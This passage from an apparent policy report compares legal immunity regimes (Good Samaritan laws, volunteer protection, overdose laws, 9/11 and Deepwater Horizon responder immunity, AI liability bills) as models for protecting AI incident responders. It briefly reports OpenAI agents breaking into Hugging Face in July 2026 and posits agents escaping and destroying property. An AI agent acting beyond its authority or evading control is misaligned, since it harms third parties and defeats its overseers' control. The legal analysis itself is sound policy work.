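The first lapse lasted about six weeks. The second began on a Saturday and ended the following Tuesday. Companies kept their protection for information they had shared before each lapse, because the U.S. Code's *Effective period* section preserves the act's effect on earlier actions.

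Sharing information during the lapses was riskier at the time but may turn out to have been protected. Wiley Rein describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. The amended text supports this reading because it describes one unbroken period from December 2015 to September 2026. But a company deciding what to share in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would later write the law this way.

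A few days after the act's first lapse began, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), from the law firm Mayer Brown, warned that information sharing "may be chilled". The Congressional Research Service suggested that, without the act's explicit permissions, the exchange of threat information and the market for outside cybersecurity services "may collapse".

A year later, Daniel gave a much less dramatic account. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. His members already had agreements and established habits, so they were probably the least likely to stop sharing. A developer without such arrangements might be more cautious.

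His evidence is only an impression, and the lapses were a weak test of the immunity's effect in any case. Companies had good reason to expect a renewal, because the act had support from both parties and a senator had introduced a bill to restore the protections retroactively. The first lapse also coincided with a partial government shutdown, and Daniel attributed the drop he reported in alerts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency over the year to cuts in staff and funding. Even an accurate count of the information exchanged would therefore not show how much of any fall was due to the loss of immunity.

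Still, the experience is evidence against the strongest predictions, because companies that were used to sharing did not stop as soon as their legal protection became uncertain. They also need information from one another to defend their own systems, so they have a reason to keep sharing apart from the law.

On 1 November 2026, 35 trade groups nevertheless asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years. They argued that defenders need to share information faster because AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly. The House version of the annual defence bill included such an extension, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

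The main obstacle to a long renewal is a dispute about free speech rather than liability. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to support one unless it includes limits on government pressure on social media companies. His complaint is mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the act. The Trump administration has asked for a simple extension. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to update the act for AI.

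On 7 December 2026 Congress still had not agreed on how to fund the government beyond 11 December. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders were preparing a large package that might include the defence bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. With neither approach settled, the act was still due to expire on 11 December.

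## Good Samaritan and volunteer protection laws

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that pass on evidence of an attack, but it gives little protection to those that do more to help. Good Samaritan laws protect people who make a mistake while voluntarily helping in an emergency. *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan* notes that all fifty states have adopted some form of these laws, despite widespread criticism that they fail to encourage anyone to help. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects people who work unpaid for charities and public bodies.

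Legislators wrote Good Samaritan and volunteer protection laws with individuals in mind, and a commercial AI developer would not meet several of their conditions. But states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers have been able to compare places with and without them. They could not do this for the PREP Act because it applies nationwide.

### The usual conditions

Good Samaritan laws vary by state, but they typically protect helpers only if they acted in an emergency, in good faith and without payment, had no earlier duty to help, and were not grossly negligent.

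The emergency requirement would exclude many AI incidents. California's law applies at the "scene of an emergency", which the state's health code defines as a situation where someone needs immediate medical attention or where emergency staff think someone might. An attack that disables a hospital's equipment could qualify, but the theft of a company's data could not. Declaring a state of emergency would not necessarily create such a scene. Ezel's *CA Opinion No. 20-301* (2022) summarizes a 2022 opinion on this question, in which the California Attorney General limited protection to places where someone needs immediate care or where emergency staff see a potential need for it. A developer working remotely would also have to persuade a court that it was at the scene.

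Good faith is easier to show. A developer that honestly tries to stop an incident would probably meet this condition even if it also hoped to protect its reputation.

A developer that lends a model for free might count as unpaid, but one that bills for its computing time would not. The requirement to be unpaid also excludes firms that clean up disasters for a living, though it does not exclude every business. Severson, a law firm, describes a California case in which an employee at a Costco petrol station intervened in a fist fight between two customers. The court held that the Good Samaritan law protected both the employee and Costco, which suggests that an ordinary wage does not count as payment for a rescue.

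The developer responsible for an incident would usually not qualify for Good Samaritan protection because it already had a duty to contain it. An uninvolved developer might not qualify either if it had already agreed by contract to help the victim with security.

There are few established practices for containing an AI incident, so a plaintiff could argue that almost any untested step was grossly negligent. The developer might have to go to trial to find out whether a jury agreed.

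### Van Horn v. Watson

In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the Supreme Court of California read a Good Samaritan law more narrowly than a rescuer would expect. Alexandra Van Horn was a passenger in a car that hit a light pole at about 45 miles per hour in 2004. Her friend Lisa Torti, who was in another car, stopped to help. Torti said she saw smoke and liquid, feared the car would "blow up", and lifted Van Horn out. Other witnesses saw no smoke, and Van Horn said Torti pulled her out "like a rag doll". Van Horn became a paraplegic and sued Torti for negligence, alleging that the rescue had damaged her spinal cord.

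California's law at the time protected anyone who gave "emergency care at the scene of an emergency" in good faith and without payment. The trial judge thought this covered Torti. According to FindLaw's *The California Supreme Court Holds That Good Samaritans Providing Nonmedical Aid*, the state Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three and held that "emergency care" meant medical care. Torti had never claimed that moving her friend was medical care, so the lawsuit could proceed.

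Justice Moreno, writing for the majority, pointed out that the provision was in a part of the health code about emergency medical services. An earlier version of the bill had protected people who transport the injured, but legislators removed that protection. He added that a broader reading would largely destroy the common-law rule that anyone who chooses to help must take reasonable care.

Justice Baxter of the Supreme Court of California dissented, objecting that the majority had rewritten the law by inserting the word "medical" twice. He gave the example of someone who dives into rough water to save a swimmer. Under the majority's reading, the swimmer could sue the rescuer over an injury suffered on the way to shore but not over one suffered during attempts to revive the swimmer on the beach.

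The legislature amended the law in 2009. The current text, reproduced in Epsten's *Health & Saf. Code §1799.102. Good Samaritan Law*, covers "emergency medical or nonmedical care". But the amendment also weakened the protection for ordinary people. They had been immune whenever they acted in good faith, but can now be liable for gross negligence. Medical, law enforcement and emergency personnel kept the stronger protection. The change applied only to new lawsuits, so it did not apply to Torti's case.

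Legislators could create the same problem for AI developers by listing the kinds of help they want to protect. If a law covered "technical assistance" during an incident, a court might decide that the term included analysing an attack but not shutting down a service that other customers relied on. California's legislature fixed its wording within a year, but a developer deciding whether to act during an incident could rely only on the original text.

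### Laws for volunteers

The Volunteer Protection Act covers a "volunteer of a nonprofit organization or governmental entity" (U.S. Code, 2020). The volunteer must be acting within their role and hold any licence the work requires. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) lists the main exceptions, which include gross negligence, wilful or criminal misconduct, and injuries caused with a motor vehicle. The act overrides state laws that protect volunteers less, though a state can opt out for lawsuits between its own citizens. When Horwitz and Mead wrote, only New Hampshire had done so.

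The act does not protect the organisation a volunteer works for. Its sponsor, Representative John Porter, said that volunteers could come forward without worrying about going to court, while the organisation would remain liable. An injured person therefore still has someone to sue, although some states separately limit the liability of charities, and a small charity may have little money. Andrew Popper, a law professor and the only witness to oppose the bill at the 1997 hearings, saw the bill as a transfer from injured people to those who injure them. He observed that victims often cannot choose who helps them.

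An AI engineer who spent a weekend helping a public hospital trace a rogue agent could qualify for the act's protection, but the engineer's employer could not. The engineer could not qualify either if the victim were a business such as Hugging Face. Extending the act to developers' employees would probably make little difference, because plaintiffs usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money.

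Congress created a similar protection for health workers in the CARES Act, the economic relief law of March 2020. Doctors, nurses and other licensed professionals who volunteered to treat covid patients were not liable for ordinary negligence, as long as they stayed within the limits of their licence and believed in good faith that the patient needed care. The protection excluded gross negligence and anyone working under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and it ended with the public health emergency in May 2023. It helped people such as retired nurses who wanted to volunteer in another state. But the law defined volunteers as people who received no payment from any source, including an insurer, so it did not cover the paid staff who treated most patients.

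The Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015, which applies in England and Wales, offers weaker protection. It grants no immunity, so a developer sued for negligence would still have to defend the case and could lose. The court must consider whether the defendant was acting for the benefit of society, had taken a generally responsible approach to other people's safety, or was acting heroically to help someone in danger, but judges could already weigh these factors before the act. One advantage for a developer is that the act applies to any "person", a word that normally includes companies in British legislation.

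### How often bystanders help anyway

If people readily help strangers without being legally obliged to, fear of lawsuits may not be much of an obstacle. David Hyman, a law professor, spent more than four years collecting records of rescues and of bystanders who failed to attempt one. The University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* gives his annual averages for the United States: 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety, 1,003 less dangerous ones, such as giving first aid, and 1.7 failures to rescue. Rescues outnumbered failures by about 740 to 1. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else.

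Hardly any of these rescuers had a legal duty to act. Hyman writes in *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* that only Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota imposed a general duty to rescue when he published the study.

The ratio is imprecise because both counts miss cases. Hyman found rescues through the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards, but many rescuers never receive one. He found failures to rescue through the media and other sources, but a bystander who walks away unseen will not appear in the news. The study does show that many people help when they have no duty to, but it cannot show how the rescuers would have behaved without any protection, because they lived in states with Good Samaritan laws.

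It is harder to draw conclusions about companies. Hyman calls rescue "an instinctive response", but a developer asked to lend a model to a rival will probably consult several managers and a lawyer first. The closest equivalent to Hyman's rescuers is an on-call engineer with the authority to shut down a system without asking anyone, who may act before thinking about liability.

### Immunity and volunteering

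Between 1984 and 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia gave some immunity to all volunteers. A few well-publicised cases had helped convince many legislators that lawsuits were driving volunteers away. In one case, a climber who became quadriplegic after a 90-foot fall sued his volunteer rescuers for $11 million, then dropped the suit.

Lawsuits against volunteers were rare. Horwitz and Mead searched 40 years of written court decisions and found only 60 such cases, most of them about matters the immunity laws would not have covered. Only seven alleged straightforward negligence. Other cases may have settled without leaving a written decision, but the organisation or its insurer would usually have paid.

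To find out whether immunity nevertheless affected people's behaviour, Horwitz and Mead used seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001, with 19,132 respondents. They compared volunteering under different laws:

| Comparison | Difference in volunteering with immunity |
|---|---|
| Any immunity against none, without adjustments | 9 percentage points higher (57% against 48%) |
| After adjusting for income, education, religion and other characteristics | 8 to 9 points higher |
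| Also adjusting for the year of the survey | 0 to 3 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Also adjusting for lasting differences between states, but not for the year | 0 to 5 points higher, not statistically significant |

The larger differences could mean that immunity encourages volunteering, or that states where people volunteer more are more likely to protect volunteers. The last two comparisons were meant to help separate these explanations, but the data were poorly suited to this. Many states had passed their laws by 1988, when the surveys began, and the federal act covered the remaining states all at once in 1997. That act had no separate effect in the states where it introduced immunity for the first time. Horwitz and Mead conclude that a link between immunity and volunteering is plausible, but do not claim to have proved that one causes the other.

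They also found no effect of immunity among people who had been asked to volunteer, though they warn that those people may have been unusually willing to begin with. In an AI incident, the victim will often ask a developer for help directly, and that personal request may outweigh a small legal risk.

Companies differ from volunteers in ways that could make immunity either more or less important. A developer's lawyers can see that a lawsuit is unlikely, whereas volunteers tended to overestimate the risk. But the developer has far more money to lose, which makes it a more attractive target. Horwitz and Mead were puzzled that volunteers did not ask charities to cover any liability. A developer is much better placed to negotiate an indemnity, provided that it does so in advance. In 1976 the vaccine makers and the government negotiated for months without reaching an agreement, and an AI developer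 may have only hours during an incident.

### Laws that protect people who report an overdose

Someone who calls an ambulance for a friend who has overdosed may fear arrest if they have been taking drugs too. Most American states and Canada have passed laws to reduce this fear. Unlike most Good Samaritan laws, these protect people who may have contributed to the emergency, which makes them the nearest equivalent to protecting a developer responsible for an AI incident. They generally cover only lesser offences, such as possessing drugs. On the same principle, a developer that reported an incident promptly might avoid a penalty for breaking its own published safety procedures but remain liable to the victims.

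GAO's *Drug Misuse* (2021) reviewed 17 studies and found a pattern of fewer opioid deaths in states with these laws, compared both with earlier years and with other states. It cautioned that few studies had examined each factor that might make a law effective. The type of protection seems to matter. *Good Samaritan laws and overdose mortality in the United States* (Hamilton, Davis and colleagues, 2021) found lower death rates where states protected callers from arrest and also made it easier to obtain naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It found no significant reduction where the law protected callers only from being charged or prosecuted. This suggests that the prospect of winning later in court does not reassure callers enough, much as it did not reassure the vaccine makers' insurers in 1976.

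Studies that look directly at whether people call for help are less encouraging. Moallef, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A drug-related Good Samaritan Law and calling emergency medical services*, interviewed 540 people in Vancouver who used drugs and had recently witnessed an overdose. The share who had called an ambulance was about 53% both before and after Canada's law took effect in May 2017. The researchers had no data for the year before or the year after the change, so they could have missed a brief effect. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* found a short-lived rise in calls in Pittsburgh after a 2015 law. By the last six months of the study, fewer than 6% of the overdose reports mentioned a call. The people in that study were using naloxone, and some may have thought they no longer needed an ambulance.

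The response is weak partly because many people do not know about the protection or do not trust it. In a small Indiana survey, *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance*, people who knew about the law were more likely to have called for help, though this may be because people already willing to call took more interest in the law. Conditions on the protection can also deter people. According to *It's a last straw situation*, a study of rural Ohio, people there can use the immunity only twice, may have to prove that they obtained a referral for addiction treatment, and do not qualify if they are on parole or probation.

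AI developers employ lawyers who would know about a liability shield, so lack of awareness should be less of a problem. Those lawyers would also study the shield's conditions more closely than a bystander would, so a vague condition might deter developers more. The overdose studies mostly concern individuals who fear arrest, so they provide little evidence about how a company would weigh civil damages.

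Overdose Good Samaritan laws offer some evidence on whether protecting people who report an emergency encourages the behaviour that caused it. *Good Samaritan Laws May Save Lives and Reduce Drug Crime*, from North Dakota State University, summarises a study of five categories of drug-selling offences. Four fell significantly after states adopted overdose laws, and the falls were larger where immunity was broader. The suggested explanation is that more emergency calls bring more police to places where people sell drugs. Legal protection for AI developers might have a similar deterrent effect if each report led to an inspection, but it would not if reports stayed confidential and regulators could not act on them.

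## Firms called in to clean up the World Trade Center site and the Deepwater Horizon spill

Good Samaritan laws mostly don't cover companies that respond to disasters for a living. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, thousands of people, many of them clean-up workers, sued such companies over injuries and illnesses. These firms, like an AI developer called in to contain an incident, had skills and equipment that few others could offer, and they charged for their work. The contractors who cleared the World Trade Center site spent years in court and then settled. The firms that fought the oil spill got nearly all the claims against them dismissed, mainly because they could prove that a federal official had directed their work.

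### The World Trade Center contractors

Construction companies sent crews and machinery to the site within hours of the towers' collapse. The city soon divided the work among four large contractors, AMEC, Bovis Lend Lease, Tully and Turner, which began without signed contracts or adequate insurance. Removing the debris took ten months, according to *In re World Trade Center Disaster Site Litigation* (Hellerstein, 2006). Alvin Hellerstein was the federal judge in charge of most of the lawsuits that followed.

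Some of the suits concerned ordinary building-site accidents. In 26 of them, mostly filed by demolition workers, the city and its contractors claimed complete immunity under what a state judge, Michael Stallman, called "two obscure state statutes". Far more people sued over the dust and fumes. They said they should have had better respirators and clearer instructions on using them, and that their lungs were permanently damaged, according to JURIST's *Federal judge permits 9/11 cleanup workers to sue NYC, Port Authority* (2006). By March 2008, people had filed 9,397 suits over health complaints, including stomach illnesses and cancer.

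The city and its contractors claimed protection under state emergency laws, including a civil defence act from 1951. The two sides disagreed about how long it could last, and David Worby, a lawyer for the workers, said it might apply at first but not for weeks or months. "At a certain point, the emergency ends," he told reporters, according to Insurance Journal (2006).

Hellerstein largely agreed. In October 2006 he held that the state laws gave some protection, but that its extent depended on the date, the place and the activity. Those were questions of fact, so the suits had to continue, including those against the contractors clearing the site. He dismissed the claims against the electricity company Consolidated Edison and the companies of Larry Silverstein, the developer who leased the towers, because they had no legal control over the area at the time (Claims Journal's *Judge Denies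 N.Y. City Immunity for Ground Zero Lawsuits* (2006)).

An AI incident may not have a clear end either. OpenAI began stopping its agents on 19 July 2026 but found another version of the model ten days later. If a law protected only emergency measures, a court would have to decide whether the later shutdown counted as one.

### The 2008 appeal

The contractors appealed before trial, hoping to avoid one. On 26 March 2008 the federal appeals court for New York ruled against them. Occupational Health & Safety's *Court* (2008) reports that the judges held they had no power to decide the state-law defences at that stage, and rejected the argument that the city should not have to take part in the litigation at all. The defendants could not use the state laws to avoid a trial, though those laws might still protect them from paying damages.

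The contractors also argued that the federal government's immunity covered them. The Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, protects the government from suits over its discretionary decisions, and the contractors said they had been carrying out such decisions. According to *no summary judgment for wtc defendants* (2008), a post on a legal news blog, the judges unanimously found the evidence insufficient. To win on this ground, the contractors needed to show that federal officials had made the safety decisions the workers complained about. The city ran the site, while federal agencies advised and monitored.

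### The federally funded insurer, the settlement and the compensation fund

Private insurers were willing to cover only a small part of the contractors' risk. In 2003 Congress told FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to provide up to $1 billion for a new insurer. The city used the money to set up the World Trade Center Captive Insurance Company in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks.

The company insured the city and its contractors rather than the workers, so part of its job was to defend them against the lawsuits. By March 2008 it had settled six claims for cuts and broken bones, for a total of $320,936, and none for respiratory disease, stomach illness or cancer. The arrangement protected the contractors well, because they did not have to pay for their own defence. But many workers and some members of Congress objected that public money was paying lawyers to fight people who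 had fallen ill while helping.

In March 2010 the two sides agreed on a settlement worth up to $657.5 million. Hellerstein rejected it, saying the workers would get too little and their lawyers too much. A revised version in June raised the maximum to $712.5 million and cut the lawyers' fees. It covered more than 10,000 people, and about 95% of them had accepted it by November.

Soon afterwards Congress passed the James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act, which became law in January 2011. The act reopened a federal compensation fund with about $2.8 billion, and applicants had to give up the right to sue. Congress later extended the fund until 2090. The fund has since awarded well over $10 billion, more than ten times the settlement.

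The same act capped the contractors' remaining liability at roughly the insurance available to them. *In re World Trade Center Disaster Site Litigation*, a 2003 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes an earlier federal law that capped the total liability of the city and the Port Authority, which owned the site. The city got its cap within months of the attacks, while the contractors waited more than nine years for theirs.

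### Responder immunity in the Clean Water Act

For oil spills, Congress settled much of this in advance. In 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, it rewrote the spill provisions of the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution. The act now requires the president to direct all federal, state and private efforts to remove the oil in a substantial spill. A federal on-scene coordinator does this on the president's behalf under a standing National Contingency Plan. In coastal waters, the coordinator is a Coast Guard officer.

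The act also protects responders. Under the text quoted in Marine Link's *Responder Immunity* (2022), a person who gives "care, assistance, or advice" is not liable for clean-up costs or damages that result, as long as the help is consistent with the plan or the president has directed it. The immunity applies to failures to act as well as to actions, and firms that charge for their work qualify. It has four exceptions:

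- It does not protect the responsible party, usually the owner or operator of the ship or well that the oil came from.
- It does not apply to personal injury or death.
- It does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.
- It does not apply to responses under a separate law on hazardous waste.

The responsible party has to pay whatever the immunity excuses the responder from paying. If a clean-up firm carelessly drags a floating barrier across an oyster bed, the bed's owner cannot sue the firm but can recover the loss from the company responsible for the spill. The PREP Act often leaves victims without such a source of compensation. The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* also preserves the owner or operator's obligation to respond to a spill immediately, so a company can't stop its own response because someone else has arrived.

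Members of Congress feared that without this immunity, "substantial financial risks and liability exposures" could deter ship operators and clean-up contractors from responding promptly. But the immunity did not cover personal injury, which became the main kind of claim against responders after Deepwater Horizon.

### The ruling for the dispersant maker

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea until July. BP, which owned the well, was a responsible party. To break up the oil, responders used about 1.8 million gallons of Corexit, a chemical dispersant, on the surface and near the well. Nalco, which made Corexit, did not decide where to use it or how much to use.

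Clean-up workers, boat crews and coastal residents later sued BP, Nalco and the firms that had carried out the clean-up, saying that oil and Corexit had caused them breathing problems, rashes, burns and other injuries. Nalco argued that federal law pre-empted the claims against it, meaning that they conflicted with that law and so could not proceed.

In *In re Oil Spill* (2012), Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed and dismissed all the claims against Nalco. He reasoned that Congress had put the coordinator in charge of the response and expected dispersants to be among the available tools. If people could sue the manufacturer afterwards, it might refuse or hesitate to supply the product in the next spill, and the coordinator would lose a tool that federal law provides for. The dispersant had already run low during this spill, and the coordinator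 had twice written to Nalco's suppliers to ask for more ingredients.

The plaintiffs reasonably replied that Congress had considered the same danger of deterring responders and still excluded personal injury from the immunity, which suggests that it wanted injured people to be able to sue. Barbier answered that a court can find that a claim conflicts with federal law even if the explicit immunity does not cover it. He allowed that other personal injury claims might survive if they did not obstruct the federal response. He did not decide whether Corexit was toxic or defective.

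Barbier's argument also depends on the prediction that firms might refuse to help without legal protection. Nalco supplied the dispersant in 2010 without such a ruling to protect it, although it may have expected one or underestimated the risk of lawsuits.

### The rulings for the clean-up firms

The clean-up firms' main defence was that they were immune because they had acted under government direction. This defence comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.*, a 1940 Supreme Court case about a contractor whose river works for the government had washed away a landowner's property. A company that carries out a federal decision shares the government's immunity if the government had the power to authorise the work and the company did not go beyond its instructions.

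Barbier (2016) accepted this defence in *In re Oil Spill* in February 2016 and dismissed most of the remaining claims. BP had hired many of the firms, but he held that they did not need a contract with the government because the coordinator controlled their work. Every day the coordinator or a representative signed a plan with detailed instructions, including on health and safety. The authorisations for dispersant set maximum volumes and specified where and how crews could apply it, and federal officials monitored the spraying. The World Trade Center contractors had no comparable evidence that federal officials were directing them.

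Barbier gave two further grounds. The firms shared the government's immunity for discretionary policy decisions, and the claims conflicted with federal law for the same reasons as those against Nalco. None of the three grounds was the responder immunity that Congress had written for such firms. The trade magazine article Marine Link's *Oil Spill Response* (2016) observes that the court "sidestepped" its exceptions for personal injury and gross negligence. The two kinds of protection differ in important ways:

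| | Responder immunity in the Clean Water Act | Immunity derived from government direction |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | The help is consistent with the national plan, or the president directs it. | The firm carries out valid federal instructions and does not exceed them. |
| Personal injury and death | Not covered | Covered |
| Gross negligence | Not covered | No separate exception, but a firm that departs from its instructions can lose protection. |
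| Who pays instead | The responsible party | Nobody automatically, though the victim may be able to sue someone else. |

According to the article, the ruling had largely removed responders' fear of lawsuits. That may be too optimistic, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Before ruling, Barbier had given the plaintiffs another chance to show that a firm had acted outside its instructions. They had to submit sworn statements saying which firm had exposed them, when and where, and which federal order it had broken. Several asked for more time to obtain documents, but he refused.

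People returned only 102 questionnaires. Thirty-eight came from clean-up workers who could no longer sue the firms because they were part of a settlement with BP. Most of the others were late, blank or incomplete, and only 11 people had answered every question on time. The low number suggests that many claims were weak, but a deckhand would also have found it hard to know which company was responsible for a particular exposure, let alone what the coordinator had told that company to do.

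In August 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed the claims of nine of those 11 plaintiffs against the clean-up firms (*In re Oil Spill*, 2016). The other two plaintiffs' claims could continue against one company, DRC Emergency Services. Nathan Fitzgerald had recovered oil-soaked barriers for DRC and died of leukaemia in 2012. His father said DRC had given Fitzgerald no protective equipment, although federal safety rules for the response required at least some protective clothing for that work. The second plaintiff, Joseph Brown, said DRC's representatives had told him not to wear any. If these accounts were true, DRC might have disobeyed federal instructions, so the judge would not grant it immunity without a further hearing.

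The Supreme Court had set a similar limit that January in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez*. A marketing company had allegedly sent Navy recruiting texts to people who had not agreed to receive them. The court held that a contractor cannot share the government's immunity if it violates both the law and the government's explicit instructions. An AI developer working under official direction would therefore need careful records of what officials told it to do and what it did.

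Even the firms that won had to defend themselves for more than five years. While the case was pending, HWCG, an oil industry group, complained in *responder immunity* that responders could face legal fees until a final decision, even if they were found not liable. HWCG wanted Congress to extend the immunity to exposure claims but keep the exception for gross negligence.

### BP's liability and its contracts

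BP settled with a large group of clean-up workers in 2012, and the settlement also released the clean-up firms from liability. Even after the rulings for the firms, workers who received a later diagnosis could still sue BP, though many have struggled to prove that the spill made them ill. *In re Deepwater Horizon BELO Cases*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a case in which the court excluded the workers' scientific experts because it considered their methods unreliable. These disputes have continued for 16 years. In June 2026, Mealey's *Panel Affirms Dismissal Of Deepwater Horizon Case After En Banc Rehearing Denied* reported that an appeals court had again upheld the dismissal of an injury case against BP.

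BP then tried to recover money from two of the firms, O'Brien's Response Management and National Response Corporation, which it had hired for nearly $2 billion under contracts with indemnity clauses. From 2017 it demanded that they cover what it owed in about 2,000 suits by their employees over illnesses diagnosed later. In *O'Brien's Response Management, L.L.C. v. BP Exploration & Production, Incorporated* (Jones, 2022), the appeals court held that O'Brien's did not have to pay for its employees' claims in these suits, because BP had not asked O'Brien's before agreeing to the settlement that created them. The court sent other parts of the dispute back for a claim-by-claim review.

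A firm can therefore defeat an injured person's lawsuit and still have to pay for the same injury under its contract with the responsible party. An AI developer that helped a rival contain an incident could end up in the same position if it signed a standard indemnity in a hurry.

BP also benefited from the coordinator's authority, even though the act excludes responsible parties from responder immunity. It had left anchors in Louisiana waters after the clean-up, and in 2013 the state ordered it to remove them. BP refused and won a ruling in 2014 that federal law pre-empted the order, according to *Winkler et al v. BP Exploration & Production, Inc* (2016), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. That case began when an oyster boat's rake caught on two of the anchors, allegedly injuring all three people on board. A legislature that wants to deny protection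 to the responsible party may therefore have to address pre-emption as well as immunity.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The source of an oil spill is usually obvious, and the Coast Guard named BP as a responsible party within about a week of the explosion. It could act quickly because the owner or operator of the source is legally responsible whether or not it was at fault. BP, its partner Anadarko and the rig's owner, Transocean, were still disputing their liability in February 2012, according to another order in *In re Oil Spill*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. A responsible party can also pay first and recover some of the money afterwards. *Fifth Circuit* (Foley, 2017) describes a case in which two groups of barges collided on the Mississippi, and the appeals court held that the company responsible for the spill could seek a contribution from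 others who were partly at fault.

AI incidents can be much harder to trace than oil spills. If OpenAI had offered technical help when it first contacted Hugging Face, three days before it traced the attack to its own agents, it would have looked like an uninvolved developer. But under a rule like the Clean Water Act's, which excludes the party responsible, it would never have had immunity, though nobody could have known that yet. Any developer that suspected its own model might be involved would take the same risk by helping.

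Making the responsible party pay also works only if someone can find that party and it has enough money. BP set aside more than $69 billion for the spill, according to Offshore Engineer's *Appeals Court Revives BP's Fight Over Deepwater Cleanup Workers' Claims*. An anonymous person running a stolen or open-weight model might have almost nothing. When nobody can identify the source of an oil spill, a federal fund financed largely by a tax on oil can pay for the clean-up and compensate victims, but AI developers pay into no such fund.

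The biggest difference is who directs the response. In a large oil spill, a federal coordinator has a legal duty to direct it. No federal official had that duty in the July intrusion, which OpenAI and Hugging Face contained themselves. Without federal instructions, they could not have claimed the immunity that protected the clean-up firms. Appointing a coordinator would help only if that person could act quickly enough, and a daily plan would be too slow for agents that can break into another company overnight. The Coast Guard authorised the first aerial use of Corexit the day after the explosion, but both versions of the product had been on a federal list since the 1990s or earlier, and regional plans had already approved its use in deeper water.

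The Clean Water Act's immunity might nevertheless suit AI developers better than it suited the clean-up firms, because it covers property damage and financial loss, which are likely results of revoking the wrong customer's access or deleting the wrong files. It would not cover the death of a hospital patient after a developer shut down a model that the hospital relied on. In that case, the developer would need a separate defence, such as proof that the government had ordered the shutdown.

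## Liability shields and liability bills for AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Congress protected oil spill responders from liability in advance and made the party responsible for the spill pay for the responders' mistakes, but it has passed nothing similar for AI. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would protect developers from lawsuits over harm their systems cause, and the Trump administration has asked federal agencies to reduce the liability of companies that report security incidents. Other bills would make developers easier to sue. None of the proposed shields is designed for incident containment work, such as shutting down a model or lending one to responders.

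Few of these ideas have become law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected congressional bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Immunity for harm that AI systems cause

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use. If a radiologist's AI system missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist but generally not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the main instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a model card, which describes what the system can do and where it fails. The immunity would not cover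 recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

The bill's rationale is that professionals decide whether to rely on a tool, and can decide well only if the developer is open about the tool's weaknesses. A developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the system can fail. This gives developers a reason to disclose problems, but 30 days is far too long when an incident is still spreading, and California's frontier AI law allows only 24 hours when lives are at risk.

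The RISE Act covers errors made by AI, so it would probably not help a developer sued for switching a system off. A hospital that lost its diagnostic tool during an emergency, for example, would be suing over the tool's absence. The nursing-home cases depended on a similar distinction between harm from a mask and harm from the lack of one.

Illinois legislators considered a much broader shield in 2026. Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers of frontier models, meaning those that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or something the model did largely on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would lose the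 protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety and transparency reports.

OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and that it would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency requirements should come with accountability.

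The threshold would give a developer little financial reason to limit damage that was already close to $1 billion. If its agents escaped through ordinary negligence and destroyed $900 million worth of property, the developer could be sued for all of it, but it would be immune if the damage reached $1 billion. Deliberately letting the incident grow, however, would probably count as reckless. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries and probably far less than $1 billion in damage, so the bill would have left OpenAI exposed to lawsuits over it.

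Both bills would stop injured people from suing over the original harm, so they would mainly help the developer responsible for it. A developer that did not cause the harm but helps contain the incident needs protection from claims about that help, which neither bill was designed to provide.

### The administration turns to lawsuits

In October 2026 the Trump administration presented lawsuits as an alternative to regulating AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

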